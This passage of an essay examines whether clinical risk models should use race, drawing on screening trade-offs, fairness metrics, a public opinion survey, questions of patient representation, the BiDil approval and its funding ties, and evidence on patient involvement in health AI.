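| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

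The gains are small, even though including race changed many people's estimates considerably, because most estimates stayed on the same side of the cutoff. Those that crossed it were usually close to it, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly cancel out.

The study's design also favoured the race-aware models. Coots and colleagues assumed that these models were accurate, and they couldn't add other variables to the race-blind versions to make up for the loss. Still, a gain of two units per 10,000 people comes to 2,000 units in a population of 10 million.

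The gains are much larger when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of adults could have statins, using race would be worth about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Many people turned away would then be far above the level of risk at which treatment is worthwhile, so a mistake in the ranking would harm them more.

The moral objections to using race are strongest where it could do a lot of good. *Predictably unequal* (2020) distinguishes using race to move someone up or down a queue for a donor organ, which affects everyone else in the queue, from using it to help a patient decide whether to take a statin. Using race is easier to defend in decisions like the one about statins, but it usually does little good there.

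### A screening programme for two groups

Suppose a health system is deciding whom to screen for a disease. Groups A and B are the same size, and the disease affects 6% of A and 3% of B. For simplicity, every healthy person screened counts as a false alarm, which causes one unit of harm through lost time, worry and further tests. Finding a case brings 19 units of benefit. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, because among 20 people at that risk, the benefit of finding one case equals the harm from 19 false alarms.

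A race-blind model that uses no other information gives everyone a risk of 4.5%, so the health system screens nobody. A race-aware model gives A its true risk of 6%, so the health system screens A. For every 1,000 people in A, screening finds 60 cases and causes 940 false alarms, a gain of 60 × 19 − 940 = 200 units. Nothing changes for B. On these figures, Manski is right, and leaving race out hurts A without helping anyone.

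However, the value of 19 doesn't come from the disease data. Changing it changes the result:

| Value of finding a case | Risk above which screening is worthwhile | Screened by the race-blind model | Screened by the race-aware model | Gain from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 7.7% | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| 19 units | 5% | Nobody | A only | 200 units per 1,000 people in A |
| 30 units | 3.2% | Everyone | A only | 70 units per 1,000 people in B |
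| 40 units | 2.4% | Everyone | Everyone | None |

At 30 units, B benefits because its members avoid screening that isn't worthwhile for them. Using race makes a difference only if finding a case is worth between about 16 and 32 false alarms. Medical studies can show how many lives early treatment saves and how often a biopsy causes an injury. But sensible people will disagree about how much a frightening month of follow-up tests should count against a small chance of a longer life, and studies can't settle that.

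Being classified by race may also harm patients. LaShyra Nolen wrote in Undark of spending half an hour on a visit centred on the patient, then having to answer the on-screen question "Black, White, or other?" before a heart risk could be calculated. The gain of 200 units is 0.2 units for each member of A. If classification harms each of them by more than that, through offence or lost trust, they are better off without the race-aware model. If B's members mind just as much, the total harm exceeds the gain once it passes 0.1 units each, since both groups have to state their race.

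Manski considered this objection and knew of no research showing how many patients take offence or how strongly. Manski finds the fear behind it understandable, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let it stop efforts to improve risk estimates. That may be true for a disease where race makes a big difference, but it isn't obvious when the benefit is 0.2 units. An economist also can't estimate the harm without asking the people who might experience it.

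The amounts at stake in real screening can be just as small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used survey data on about 18,000 US adults. Among Asian Americans to whom a race-blind model gave a 1% risk of diabetes, about 2% had it, above the recommended screening cutoff of 1.5%. Yet assuming a screening costs $100, using race was worth just under $8 per Asian person, about $1.60 per White person, and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic person. Coots and colleagues conclude that a loss of trust could outweigh gains of this size. But most patients may not mind being asked their race, in which case even a gain of $8 is worth having.

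Finally, the records may be wrong. Suppose half of A's cases go undiagnosed. The data then show a risk of 3% in both groups, so even a race-aware model leaves A unscreened. The model would still look accurate if tested against the same records. If more than half of A's cases were missing, the race-aware model would give A a lower risk than B.

Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment can fail in this way when a model learns from a biased record of the outcome. A similar problem arises with models that predict doctors' decisions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that including race might lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission from the emergency department. The paper suggests that race may be more useful for checking such models than as an input to them.

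### Who can supply the missing numbers

The screening example needs information from several kinds of people:

| What the health system needs to know | Who is best placed to say |
|---|---|
| The risk in each group, and how uncertain it is | Statisticians |
| What follow-up tests and early treatment do to patients, and whether a better measurement could replace race | Clinicians |
| Whose cases are missing from the records, and how race got into them | Data collectors |
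| How many false alarms a found case is worth | Patients who might be screened, from both groups |
| What it costs someone to be classified by race | Members of the group concerned |
| Whether the law allows the use of race, and who comes first if places are scarce | Lawmakers |

Nobody on this list could make the decision alone. Patients can't tell from experience that the disease affects 6% of their group, and a statistician who decides how much finding a case is worth has made a moral choice on their behalf. In practice, the panel that writes a clinical guideline often makes that choice without stating it. If the panel sets a cutoff of 5%, it has in effect decided that finding one case is worth 19 false alarms.

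When a decision affects only one patient, the health system can leave much of the value judgment to her. A doctor could tell a woman her risk and let her weigh the possibility of a false alarm herself. The doctor could even ask whether she wants race included and explain how it changes her estimated risk. This won't work for a waiting list, where moving one patient up moves others down.

### When measures of fairness conflict

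People can agree on all the risks and still disagree about which result is fair. In their review, Coots and colleagues examine a lung cancer model that shows the problem goes beyond the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Experts recommend a scan for people whose estimated risk is above 2%. Someone who wants equality could ask for every group to have the same cutoff, the same share of people screened, or the same share of cancers missed.

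| Group | Share screened at the 2% cutoff | Share of people with cancer missed at the 2% cutoff | Cutoff needed to screen 62% of every group | Cutoff needed to miss about 15% in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

These aims conflict because risk is spread differently in each group. More Black people in the data had a high estimated risk, so a single cutoff selects more of them. Many Hispanic people who turned out to have cancer had low estimated risks, so the same cutoff misses more of them. To equalise either the selection rate or the miss rate, a hospital must use a stricter cutoff for some groups than others. Either change would deny scans to some Black people who would benefit, even though Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer in the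 country.

Coots and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop trying to equalise such figures and do whatever benefits patients most. They point out that an equal screening rate would scan many low-risk Asian and Hispanic people, some of whom would have painful, unnecessary biopsies. This is a strong argument when there are enough scans for everyone who needs one.

But it assumes that 2% is the right cutoff for every group and that the risk estimates are sound. If Hispanic patients cared more about catching a cancer early, a cutoff of 1.1% might suit them well. About 90% of participants in the trial that supplied the data were White, so the estimates for everyone else are less certain. A person could also accept slightly worse results overall in return for more equal ones. Coots and colleagues allow for this with kidney transplants, saying that policymakers might prefer some parity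 between groups and should address the trade-off openly.

A model can also pass one test of fairness and fail another. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes four models that predicted which of 112,077 patients would return to hospital after colorectal cancer surgery. Error rates differed significantly between racial groups in all four. The researchers then applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction and flags a model if the ratio falls outside roughly 0.8 to 1.25. The models passed this test for Black patients compared with White patients. Someone has to decide whether a rule designed for hiring is suitable for surgery, and collecting more data won't settle that question.

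A calculator for urinary infections in young children shows how much depends on the measure. It helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions.

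The new version came significantly closer to catching the same share of infections in Black children as in other children. Compared with the old version, it added a catheter recommendation for 27 of 112 Black children and removed it for seven. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for eight and removed it for 35. Yet the children's expected benefit hardly changed, going from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale that combined the possible outcomes. The racial gap in expected benefit shrank by about half, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

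Anderson and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers should judge fairness by what happens to patients as well as by predictions, but they valued each outcome by what it might cost an insurer or patient in dollars. Parents might value the outcomes differently, and a parent who held down a screaming toddler for a catheter might disagree with one whose child's infection went untreated. With other values, the two versions might not have come out equal.

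Neither this study nor the ones by Coots and colleagues asked patients or parents for those values. People in the Health Foundation's workshops wanted both accuracy and no worse care for any group. Those wishes give little guidance on lung cancer screening, where a single cutoff for everyone misses 44% of the cancers in one group and 10% in another.

A more useful study would present the trade-off in plain numbers. Researchers could ask participants, for example, how many extra scans of healthy Hispanic people they would accept to find one more cancer, then ask again without naming the group. If the answers changed, the researchers would know that participants cared about more than the total number of cancers found. Shazia Siddique, a University of Pennsylvania physician who led a review of clinical algorithms and health disparities, said at the meeting covered by TechTarget that it matters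 who makes these trade-offs. Answering such questions would give patients a part in making them.

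## Who can speak for a racial group

Even when a committee explains a trade-off to patients in plain numbers, it still has to decide which patients to ask. More than 40 million people in the United States identify as Black, and they disagree about race in medicine. Committees usually hear from a few of them, or from an organisation that claims to represent many more.

### What people say when asked directly

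*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large national survey on the question. In September 2024 the polling company YouGov invited 2,638 US adults to fill in an online questionnaire, and 1,997 finished it. The researchers dropped 247 who failed checks on attention and quality, leaving 1,750. The sample deliberately included extra Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the country as a whole.

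Most people wanted doctors to use race. Given the choice, 79.8% preferred a doctor who uses all available information, including race, and 20.1% preferred one who leaves race out. The groups differed:

| Group | Respondents | Wanted race left out | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 377 | 28.8% | 24–34% |
| Hispanic | 269 | 30.4% | 24–37% |
| Asian | 275 | 17.2% | 12–22% |
| White | 730 | 17.1% | 14–20% |

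On these figures, fewer than a third of Black patients want race out of medicine, so a campaigner can't present that as the view of Black patients in general. But more than a quarter do mind its use, and a statistician who says that patients don't mind is ignoring them.

The survey's wording probably increased support for using race, since few people would ask a doctor to ignore information. Among respondents, 22.0% agreed that there are no circumstances in which a doctor should use their race, only 49.7% disagreed, and the rest did neither. But just 8.8% said they would be uncomfortable with a cancer risk calculator that used race.

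On the same question, more respondents were uncomfortable with a calculator that used their postcode (22.3%) or income (39.3%) than with one that used race. The published results don't show why. Perhaps people expect a doctor who knows their income to offer them cheaper care. A hospital that wants to replace race with social information, such as income, should ask patients whether they prefer this instead of assuming they do.

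The survey reached only people who use the internet, read English well and had agreed to join a standing panel. Only 17 respondents were American Indian or Alaska Native. If five of the 17 had wanted race left out, the true share in that population could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%, so the survey provides almost no information about that group's views. The questions were also hypothetical, and only 8.6% of respondents recalled anyone telling them that their race had played a part in a medical decision.

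Diao and colleagues warn that preferences alone can't justify including or excluding race, and that accuracy, equity and patients' outcomes also matter. Their coauthor Neil Powe co-chaired the eGFR task force, which had no national figures of this kind to consult when it recommended a formula without race in 2021.

### What a small panel misses

The task force had two patients. If a similar committee picks two Black patients at random, and 28.8% of Black patients want race left out, there is a 51% chance (0.712 × 0.712) that neither holds that view and the committee never hears it from a patient member. The two patients would also agree 59% of the time, and the rest of the committee could easily mistake their agreement for a consensus among Black patients.

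With ten patients, the chance of missing the view altogether falls to about 3%. Rarer views take many more people to find:

| Share of the group who hold the view | Chance that 2 people all lack it | Chance that 10 people all lack it | Chance that 30 people all lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.8% | 51% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 21% |

Real committees don't pick patients at random. A doctor asked to suggest a patient will probably think of someone articulate who gets on well with the clinic, so dissent may be rarer than the table shows. Having a dissenter on the panel isn't enough either, because one person might not want to argue with nine others. About one in seven panels of ten would have exactly one member who wanted race left out.

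A committee's patient members don't need to represent every opinion in proportion. One member is enough to spot a flaw in a plan, however few people agree with her. A survey is a better way to count opinions, but patient members are more useful for explaining their reasons and objecting to a draft before it is final.

### When shared experience matters

Some people think only a Black person can represent Black patients, while others think anyone who will defend their interests can. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge took a position between the two in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), answering the title's question with a conditional yes. She accepted that choosing representatives for a shared trait can encourage the belief that everyone in a group thinks alike, and that people may be less critical of a poor representative because she is one of their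 own.

Mansbridge thought these drawbacks were worth accepting in certain conditions. Shared experience helps when a history of mistrust makes it hard for the group to talk frankly with outsiders, and when the group's interests on an issue haven't yet taken shape. She also argued more broadly that seeing members of the group in office counters an old belief that they are unfit to govern, and makes institutions more legitimate in the eyes of people those institutions once excluded.

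Race in health AI fits her conditions well, especially the one about unsettled interests. Most patients have never had reason to consider the inputs to a triage model, so nobody can look up what Black patients think about them. A representative has to work out on the spot how a proposal would affect people, and having been a patient in the same position helps. If a group had already debated and voted on the issue, a representative of any race could carry out its decision.

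*Development and Integration of Community Advisory Boards to Inform Research* (Corradi, Meléndez and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a research project on racism and kidney failure. At a meeting in Baltimore, an advisory board member told the researchers about a father who had left school after junior high. His doctors never checked whether he understood them, and all he could tell his family was that he was going for another operation. The researchers already included education as a variable in their statistical models, but the story suggested how a lack of it could lead to worse care.

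The father himself wasn't at the meeting. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. People usually get into such meetings through education, money or connections, so they may have little in common with the group's worst-off members. A patient who can't follow what his doctors say, for example, is unlikely to join a two-hour video call about statistics.

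Táíwò also thinks deference lets powerful people off too lightly, since they can hand over responsibility for a hard decision and feel they have behaved well. He would rather judge a process by what it achieves. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents with lead in their tap water worked with scientists who could prove it was there. A hospital that took this advice would ask what the board wanted to find out and then pay for the test, rather than ask a Black board member whether to use race and treat the answer as final.

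These arguments are compatible. Mansbridge gives reasons for choosing people who share an experience, and Táíwò explains why including them isn't enough. Both make it important to decide which experience counts. For the kidney formula, having been on dialysis may matter as much as being Black. A Black kidney specialist and a Black patient who takes two buses to the dialysis centre could disagree about a lot.

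### Election, nomination, open recruitment and random selection

Elections give a representative the clearest authority because voters can remove her, but a minority can lose every seat. From 2001 to 2022, New Zealand's voters chose seven members of each district health board, which ran local hospitals. The health minister could appoint up to four more, and by law had to try to ensure that every board had at least two Māori members. This safeguard made sense where Māori voters were too few to elect anyone themselves.

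An organisation can also hold votes among its own members. At the NAACP's national conventions, any member can propose a resolution and vote on it, and the number of proposals about AI has grown quickly over the past two. These votes give the NAACP a good claim to speak for its members, but a weaker claim to speak for Black people who never joined. Most of the detail in its advice on health AI, however, comes from an appointed task force.

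The United States already has health boards with more power than most advisory panels. Community health centres that receive federal grants must generally give patients most seats on their governing boards, and those patients must reflect the people the centre treats, including by race. Each centre decides how to select these board members. The boards approve the budget and choose the director, so they could also approve or reject AI tools, and no new body would be needed.

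AI developers rarely hold elections to choose who represents a group. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Most worked through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and project researchers usually made first contact. Some projects left out people who were hard to reach or only indirectly involved, including the patients in one project on a tool for health workers. Many recorded too little about their recruitment for anyone to judge it.

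Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that if you stay too close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Cold calls reached new groups but often got no reply. Another researcher regretted leaving out a group, and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. The interview sample is small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they also found their interviewees through their own networks.

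The kidney project recruited one advisory board through an established organisation and another without one. In Baltimore, the researchers invited members of a faith-based alliance for kidney health that one of them already directed, and 15 people joined. In Pittsburgh they had no such group, so they asked each recruit to suggest others. They got six people, soon lost some to new jobs and other commitments, and held only two meetings before combining the boards. Working through an existing organisation was easier, but a board recruited through a religious alliance may hear less from patients who have no ties to a church.

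Open recruitment lets anyone apply, which avoids giving an organisation control over who gets in. But it tends to attract people with spare time and a prior interest in the subject, as AIM-AHEAD found when its listening sessions filled up with professionals. Quotas can partly correct this. NICE, which decides what treatments the health service in England should pay for, used to run a Citizens Council of 30 people. It advertised for members, then chose among the applicants so that the council resembled the population.

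Citizens' juries go further in letting ordinary people judge. Organisers assemble a small group that resembles the public, often by drawing names at random. The members hear evidence for several days before reaching a view. In 2019 two English juries of 18 people each considered whether AI should be as accurate as possible or make decisions that can be explained. Van der Veer and colleagues report in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021) that the jurors generally preferred accuracy in the two medical examples, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients.

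Random selection from the whole population doesn't work well for a question about a minority. About 4% of people in England are Black, so a jury of 18 drawn at random would include no Black person nearly half the time. Quotas can guarantee one or two Black members, but they then have to speak for everyone else in the group. Organisers could instead draw the whole jury from the group, but they would need a list of the group's members, and many hospitals' records of race are too unreliable to provide one. Inviting patients at random and asking them how they identify would cost more but work better.

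A hospital could reasonably combine these methods. It might take half its patient members from organisations, which can brief them and replace them when they leave, and choose the other half at random from patients with the condition the model is for. If the two halves disagreed, the hospital would learn that the organisations' view wasn't the only one.

### Who backed BiDil

Organisations also need money, which sometimes comes from a company with a stake in the decision. The best-documented case concerns BiDil, which the FDA approved in June 2005 for heart failure in patients who identify as Black. According to *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* (2025), it is still the only drug the agency has approved for a single race.

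BiDil combines two older generic drugs that relax the blood vessels. Its inventor, the cardiologist Jay Cohn, first patented it for patients of any race. The FDA rejected it in 1997 because its trials weren't designed to win drug approval. Cohn went back to the old data and found that BiDil seemed to work especially well in Black patients, although only 49 of them had taken it, according to the Science History Institute's podcast *Black Pills* (2023). He then got a second patent, for treating Black patients. Roberts (2011), in *What's Wrong with Race-Based Medicine?*, notes that this patent lasted until 2020, 13 years longer than the original.

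The company NitroMed licensed the patent and tested BiDil on 1,050 Black patients, with the Association of Black Cardiologists as co-sponsor. The researchers stopped the trial early because BiDil had cut the risk of death by 43%. The trial couldn't show that the drug worked better in Black patients than in anyone else, because all the participants were Black.

None of the members of the public who spoke to the FDA's advisers in June 2005 opposed approving the drug, but several objected to approving it only for Black patients, according to MDedge's *FDA Approves Combo Drug for HF in Blacks*. Speakers from the NAACP and the National Minority Health Month Foundation supported approval unconditionally. So did Donna Christensen, a doctor and member of the Congressional Black Caucus, who presented approval as a remedy for centuries of denied treatment.

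Charles Rotimi, a researcher at Howard University, said rejecting the drug would be tragic and approving it for Black people alone would be "just as tragic". Charles Curry, president of the International Society on Hypertension in Blacks and a member of the Association of Black Cardiologists, strongly supported approval but worried about restricting it to Black patients. He asked whether anyone would limit the results of a famous Scandinavian trial to Scandinavians. BioCentury's *'Race as a surrogate'* (2005) reported that the advisers nonetheless favoured a label for Black patients only, which some African American medical groups condemned.

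### Who paid whom

NitroMed had financial ties to several of BiDil's supporters. Curry had received money from the company as an investigator in the trial. AlterNet's *A Bitter Pill for Black Hearts* (2005) put NitroMed's payments to the Association of Black Cardiologists at $200,000, though this figure comes from a hostile opinion column. Clyde Yancy, who later wrote the association's public defence of the drug, disclosed that he consulted for the company.

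The largest known sum went to the NAACP, which NitroMed promised $1.5 million over three years in December 2005. The Pink Sheet's *NitroMed/NAACP alliance* reports that the money would help pay for a paper on African American health care and an advocacy plan. The NAACP later promoted BiDil in Black communities. Juan Cofield, who led its New England branch, also told federal officials that all Medicare drug plans should have to cover BiDil, according to California Healthline's *NAACP Criticizes Medicare Coverage Policy for BiDil*. The drug cost $1,400 to $2,800 a year.

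NitroMed and the NAACP announced the grant six months after the NAACP had spoken in favor of the drug, so the grant is poor evidence that the company bought that testimony. It is more relevant to the promotion and lobbying that followed.

The organisations had a serious defence. In Real Health's *NAACP and NitroMed Announce Partnership to Narrow Disparities in Cardiovascular Healthcare*, the NAACP's president, Bruce Gordon, said that making a life-saving drug available fitted the organisation's long-standing belief in affordable care. Keith Ferdinand, a leader of the Association of Black Cardiologists who ran two of the trial's sites, told the Science History Institute that he had seen patients die of heart failure and wanted to help them. The trial also gave patients free drugs and expensive heart scans. Ferdinand resented the suggestion that anyone had bought the association's support,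 and said the association had never meant to create a "Black drug".

Yancy made a similar case in Scientific American's *The Association of Black Cardiologists Responds to "Race In A Bottle"*. He agreed that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for genes. But he wrote that fewer than 10% of Black patients with heart failure were getting either BiDil or the two generics. He blamed this partly on the public argument about race.

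At a conference in 2006, Roberts said that African Americans had reached no consensus on race-based drugs. Cofield told her that they had, citing the NAACP and the Association of Black Cardiologists. When Roberts replied that even the Black people in the room didn't agree about BiDil, he accused her of "jeopardizing the lives of black people".

The FDA hearing had already shown that Roberts was right about the consensus. No single organisation could have represented all the positions among Black thinkers that Roberts had set out in an earlier article, *Is Race-Based Medicine Good for Us?* (2008). Some wanted medicine to pay attention to race to make up for past neglect. Others, such as the sociologist Paul Gilroy, wanted to abandon racial categories. Some conservatives opposed the use of race in social policy but would allow it in medical research.

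Cofield's accusation was also unfair, because Roberts wanted the FDA to approve BiDil for everyone. Black patients would have gained just as much from a drug without a racial label, but NitroMed would have gained less, since its longer patent covered only Black patients. The company's and the patients' interests were therefore most likely to differ over the label, and an organisation that took NitroMed's money should have been especially careful about it.

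Ferdinand and his colleagues could answer that no company would have paid for the trial without the patent, and Cohn has said much the same. This is a good argument for having run the trial on those terms but a weaker one for the label, because by June 2005 the company had already paid for the trial and everyone knew the result. Even Jonathan Kahn, the legal scholar who became BiDil's best-known critic, thinks its Black supporters acted to help patients quickly, not out of greed, and didn't consider what the label would imply about Black bodies.

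BiDil reached few of the patients people had claimed to speak for. In its early years only about 1% of Black Americans with heart failure took it, according to KFF Health News' *'Lackluster' Sales of First FDA-Approved Racially Targeted Rx Drug Related to Cost*, and many doctors thought the racial marketing had put people off. A later study of more than 76,000 people found no significant reduction in deaths or hospital stays, and no difference between racial groups. That study wasn't a randomised trial, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it doesn't support the idea that the drug needed a racial label.

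### Keeping representatives independent

An AI company could easily repeat the pattern by paying a patient group that then endorses its model, whether race-aware or race-blind. Disclosure helps, and it is why anyone can weigh what Yancy and Curry said. But readers can't tell from a disclosure how much the money influenced the person who took it, and often that person doesn't know either.

A stricter rule would stop an organisation from nominating people to judge a product if it has taken money from the seller. The NAACP, which wrote its white paper on health AI with the drug company Sanofi, could still advise hospitals on most AI tools but not on Sanofi's. Hospitals should also ask an organisation how it arrived at its position and whether any members disagreed. If the FDA's advisers had asked this about BiDil, they might have learned that Curry had hesitated to lend the cardiologists' name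 to the trial because he foresaw that people would think they were endorsing a drug for Black patients only.

Small groups can't realistically refuse all outside money. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that community organisations need payment for their staff's time as well as for the participants'. If nobody pays, only people who can afford to volunteer will take part. The kidney project used a federal research grant to pay its board members $50 for each two-hour meeting. A grant like this doesn't tie members to a vendor, but the government can cancel it, as it did while the project's researchers were setting up a joint board that would meet more often.

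### Asking each patient instead

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by telling each patient how a model uses race and letting her decide. The survey strongly supports this idea. In it, 31.3% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable if a doctor used race without asking, but only 8.3% would be uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why. This difference of 23 percentage points is about twice the gap between Black and White respondents on leaving race out. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ, but many people seem to mind the secrecy more than the use of race.

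In the earlier screening example, a woman in group A has a 6% risk according to the race-aware model and 4.5% according to the race-blind one. Screening is worthwhile above a 5% risk. Her doctor could show her both figures, explain that the disease is more common in her group, and ask which she would rather use. If she dislikes being classified by race, she can use the lower figure or decide for herself whether she wants the test. Another patient can choose differently, and neither has to accept a representative's opinion.

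For this to work, the hospital needs two properly fitted models. As the kidney formula showed, it can't just delete the race term for patients who object. The doctor also has to be able to say what race stands for in the model. If the developer can't explain that in a sentence a patient would understand, the hospital has a good reason not to use race in the model at all.

A dozen models may process a hospital patient's data in a day, and nobody will have time to discuss each one with her. The hospital could instead let her opt out once of having her race used in predictions. But that wouldn't stop a model from inferring her race from other data, or a language model from reading it in a doctor's note. The hospital should ask separately for permission to use her race in testing for bias. If one opt-out covered both uses and more than a quarter of Black patients chose it, the hospital's audits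 would lack data on many of the people they are meant to protect.

Patients on a waiting list can't each choose their own formula, because the same one has to apply to everyone. The people who choose it therefore need a claim to act for all of them.

Even when a decision affects only one patient, someone has to write the explanation and choose the software's default in case she expresses no preference. Most people will probably keep the default. A patient panel can help choose it, and the hospital can then check the panel's choice against a survey of the patients it treats.

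## Whether involving people changes decisions or health

Researchers know a fair amount about who takes part but very little about whether involvement affects anyone's health. For involvement to improve health, patients or communities have to take part and influence a decision, and the model or policy has to change as a result. Doctors then have to treat people differently because of that change, and those people's health has to improve. A hospital can choose its patient panel carefully and then ignore its advice, or follow the advice without making anyone healthier.

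Some arguments for involving people don't depend on whether it improves health. If the argument is that patients are owed a say in a formula that ranks them for a kidney, it is enough that they have real influence, whatever happens to transplant rates. But the claim that models will be better because patients know things developers don't is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

### How often patients take part

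*Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) included 21 of about 10,880 papers, a count often taken as proof that health AI rarely involves communities. Any paper that used data from outside academic hospitals was included, and in 20 of the 21 the community contributed only data. One paper, for example, analysed public Twitter posts from state Medicaid agencies and insurers. Only one team worked with people from the community on its model, which detected child abuse, and those people were paediatricians and child protection officials.

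Loftus and colleagues may also have left some projects out of their count, such as those whose teams wrote only about "patient involvement", because they searched for papers containing "community" or "rural".

*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) started with 819 papers and ended with nine. Value-sensitive design is a method that builds a technology around what the people it affects consider important, such as privacy or fairness. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the nine as showing "meaningful engagement with value-sensitive design". Three of them consulted only clinicians, and a fourth surveyed employees of a Swiss insurance company, so the phrase does not mean that all nine meaningfully engaged patients. Long and colleagues also found that the nine paid little attention to equity or justice.

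Reporting checklists give a better idea of how common involvement is. Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on prediction models, researchers should describe patient and public involvement or state that there was none. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025) applied it to 45 recent papers on cancer in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, and none reported any involvement. In *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, one of 13 studies that predicted flare-ups of chronic lung disease reported involvement. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, eight of nine studies on breast cancer records didn't mention it.

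At most two of these 67 papers (about 3%) reported involving patients or the public. *Patient Bridge Role* cites an analysis of 3,000 papers from 2020 that put the figure for health research generally at about 21%. The 3% is only a rough guide to health AI as a whole, because some teams may have involved patients without reporting it and 54 of the 67 papers are about cancer.

The checklist has no question about patients' race, so we can't tell from these counts whether Black or Native American patients take part less often than others. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a breakdown. It reviews 40 projects that involved patients, carers or the public, at most two of which used AI. Four projects worked in closer partnership with communities, mainly on tools for underserved or culturally specific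 groups, such as a health website for Hmong people.

Of the 40 projects, 32 involved people in early design and 10 while introducing the tool. None involved them in governing or monitoring it afterwards, which is when a hospital would discover if it was failing one racial group. Dantas and colleagues attribute this partly to patients' lack of technical knowledge and partly to developers keeping decisions about data and validation to themselves.

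### The charge of token participation

Critics say that much of this involvement is for show. In 2022 the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues attacked what they called "participation-washing". In Kim and colleagues' summary of the critique, designers benefit at participants' expense and use their presence to make undemocratic decisions look as if they were agreed. Part of the problem is that "participation" can mean simply doing work for a project, such as labelling skin photographs for a cancer model, with no say in what the model is for. In the 37 AI projects that Kim and colleagues examined, researchers mostly recruited the system's future users or people who create and label data.

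Also in 2022, Birhane and colleagues proposed judging such projects by how much they empower the people who take part. In 2023, the computing researcher Fernando Delgado and colleagues distinguished four modes of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. *Critical conversations*, a paper on a chatbot for children's intensive care, reports their finding that current practice is mostly consultative.

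Health researchers also complain of tokenism in their own field. Lammons, Buffardi and Marks (2025), in *Measuring impacts of patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE)*, trace some of it to funders. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research requires every project it funds to involve the public, and a team short of time may hold one meeting to satisfy the rule. A law requiring community involvement in health AI would produce more meetings, but researchers' experience gives little reason to expect that it would shift power by itself.

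Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), who support participation and argue for a "right to AI" in *Position*, agree that people can be present without having any real power. They propose giving participants more power through measures such as local AI councils, public audits and collective ownership of data. They accept that hospitals' need for technical oversight may limit how much power participants can have.

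The reply is consistent, but it makes the case for participation harder to test, because supporters can dismiss any disappointing project as not genuinely participatory. They should therefore define genuine participation before they see the results.

Consultation can be useful even without giving people power over decisions, as long as researchers describe it honestly. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, which reports a trial about explaining AI to surgical patients, is a good model. Three advisers with experience as patients helped remove technical and promotional wording from the materials. The researchers state that public contributors had no authority over the trial's design or choice of outcomes, and did not change the analysis plan.

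### Signs of real influence

An outsider can often judge how much influence a panel has by asking a few practical questions:

| What to check | Suggests influence | Suggests display |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Patients join while the purpose and inputs are still open | Patients join once the model works |
| Budget | The panel can pay for its own expert or test | The hospital pays only for attendance |
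| Access to results | The panel sees error rates for each racial group, including bad ones | The panel sees a presentation |
| Response to advice | The hospital publishes each recommendation and what it did about it | The hospital thanks the panel in its annual report |
| Power to stop | The panel can suspend the model under agreed rules | The panel can raise concerns |

What patients can change depends on when they are involved. When Abejirinde and colleagues held their workshop in Peel in May 2024, both diabetes models were already finished. The team was still designing the dashboard that would display the results, and asked for feedback on it that day. Few patients or community representatives had come to the project's first meeting six months earlier.

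Publishing responses to advice is the easiest of these measures, and a hospital has little excuse not to do it. HHS published its responses for its rule on clinical tools, and a hospital could do the same on a single page.

These signs still can't prove that a panel changed anything, because patients with full voting rights might agree with the developers. A better test is to have the developers write down their plans before the panel meets. If they plan to include race and later leave it out, the record shows that they changed their minds after hearing from patients. This is more reliable than asking everyone a year later what they remember, though it doesn't show that patients were the reason for the change.

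### Whether the model changes

The most detailed evidence on design comes from *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies of AI tools that help clinicians make decisions. In six of the studies, participants helped identify the variables for training the model, so they can be involved in the kind of decision that determines whether a model uses race. More often, participants shaped the screens and explanations that users see. In about half of the studies, they also raised problems with the data, such as incomplete records or poor labels.

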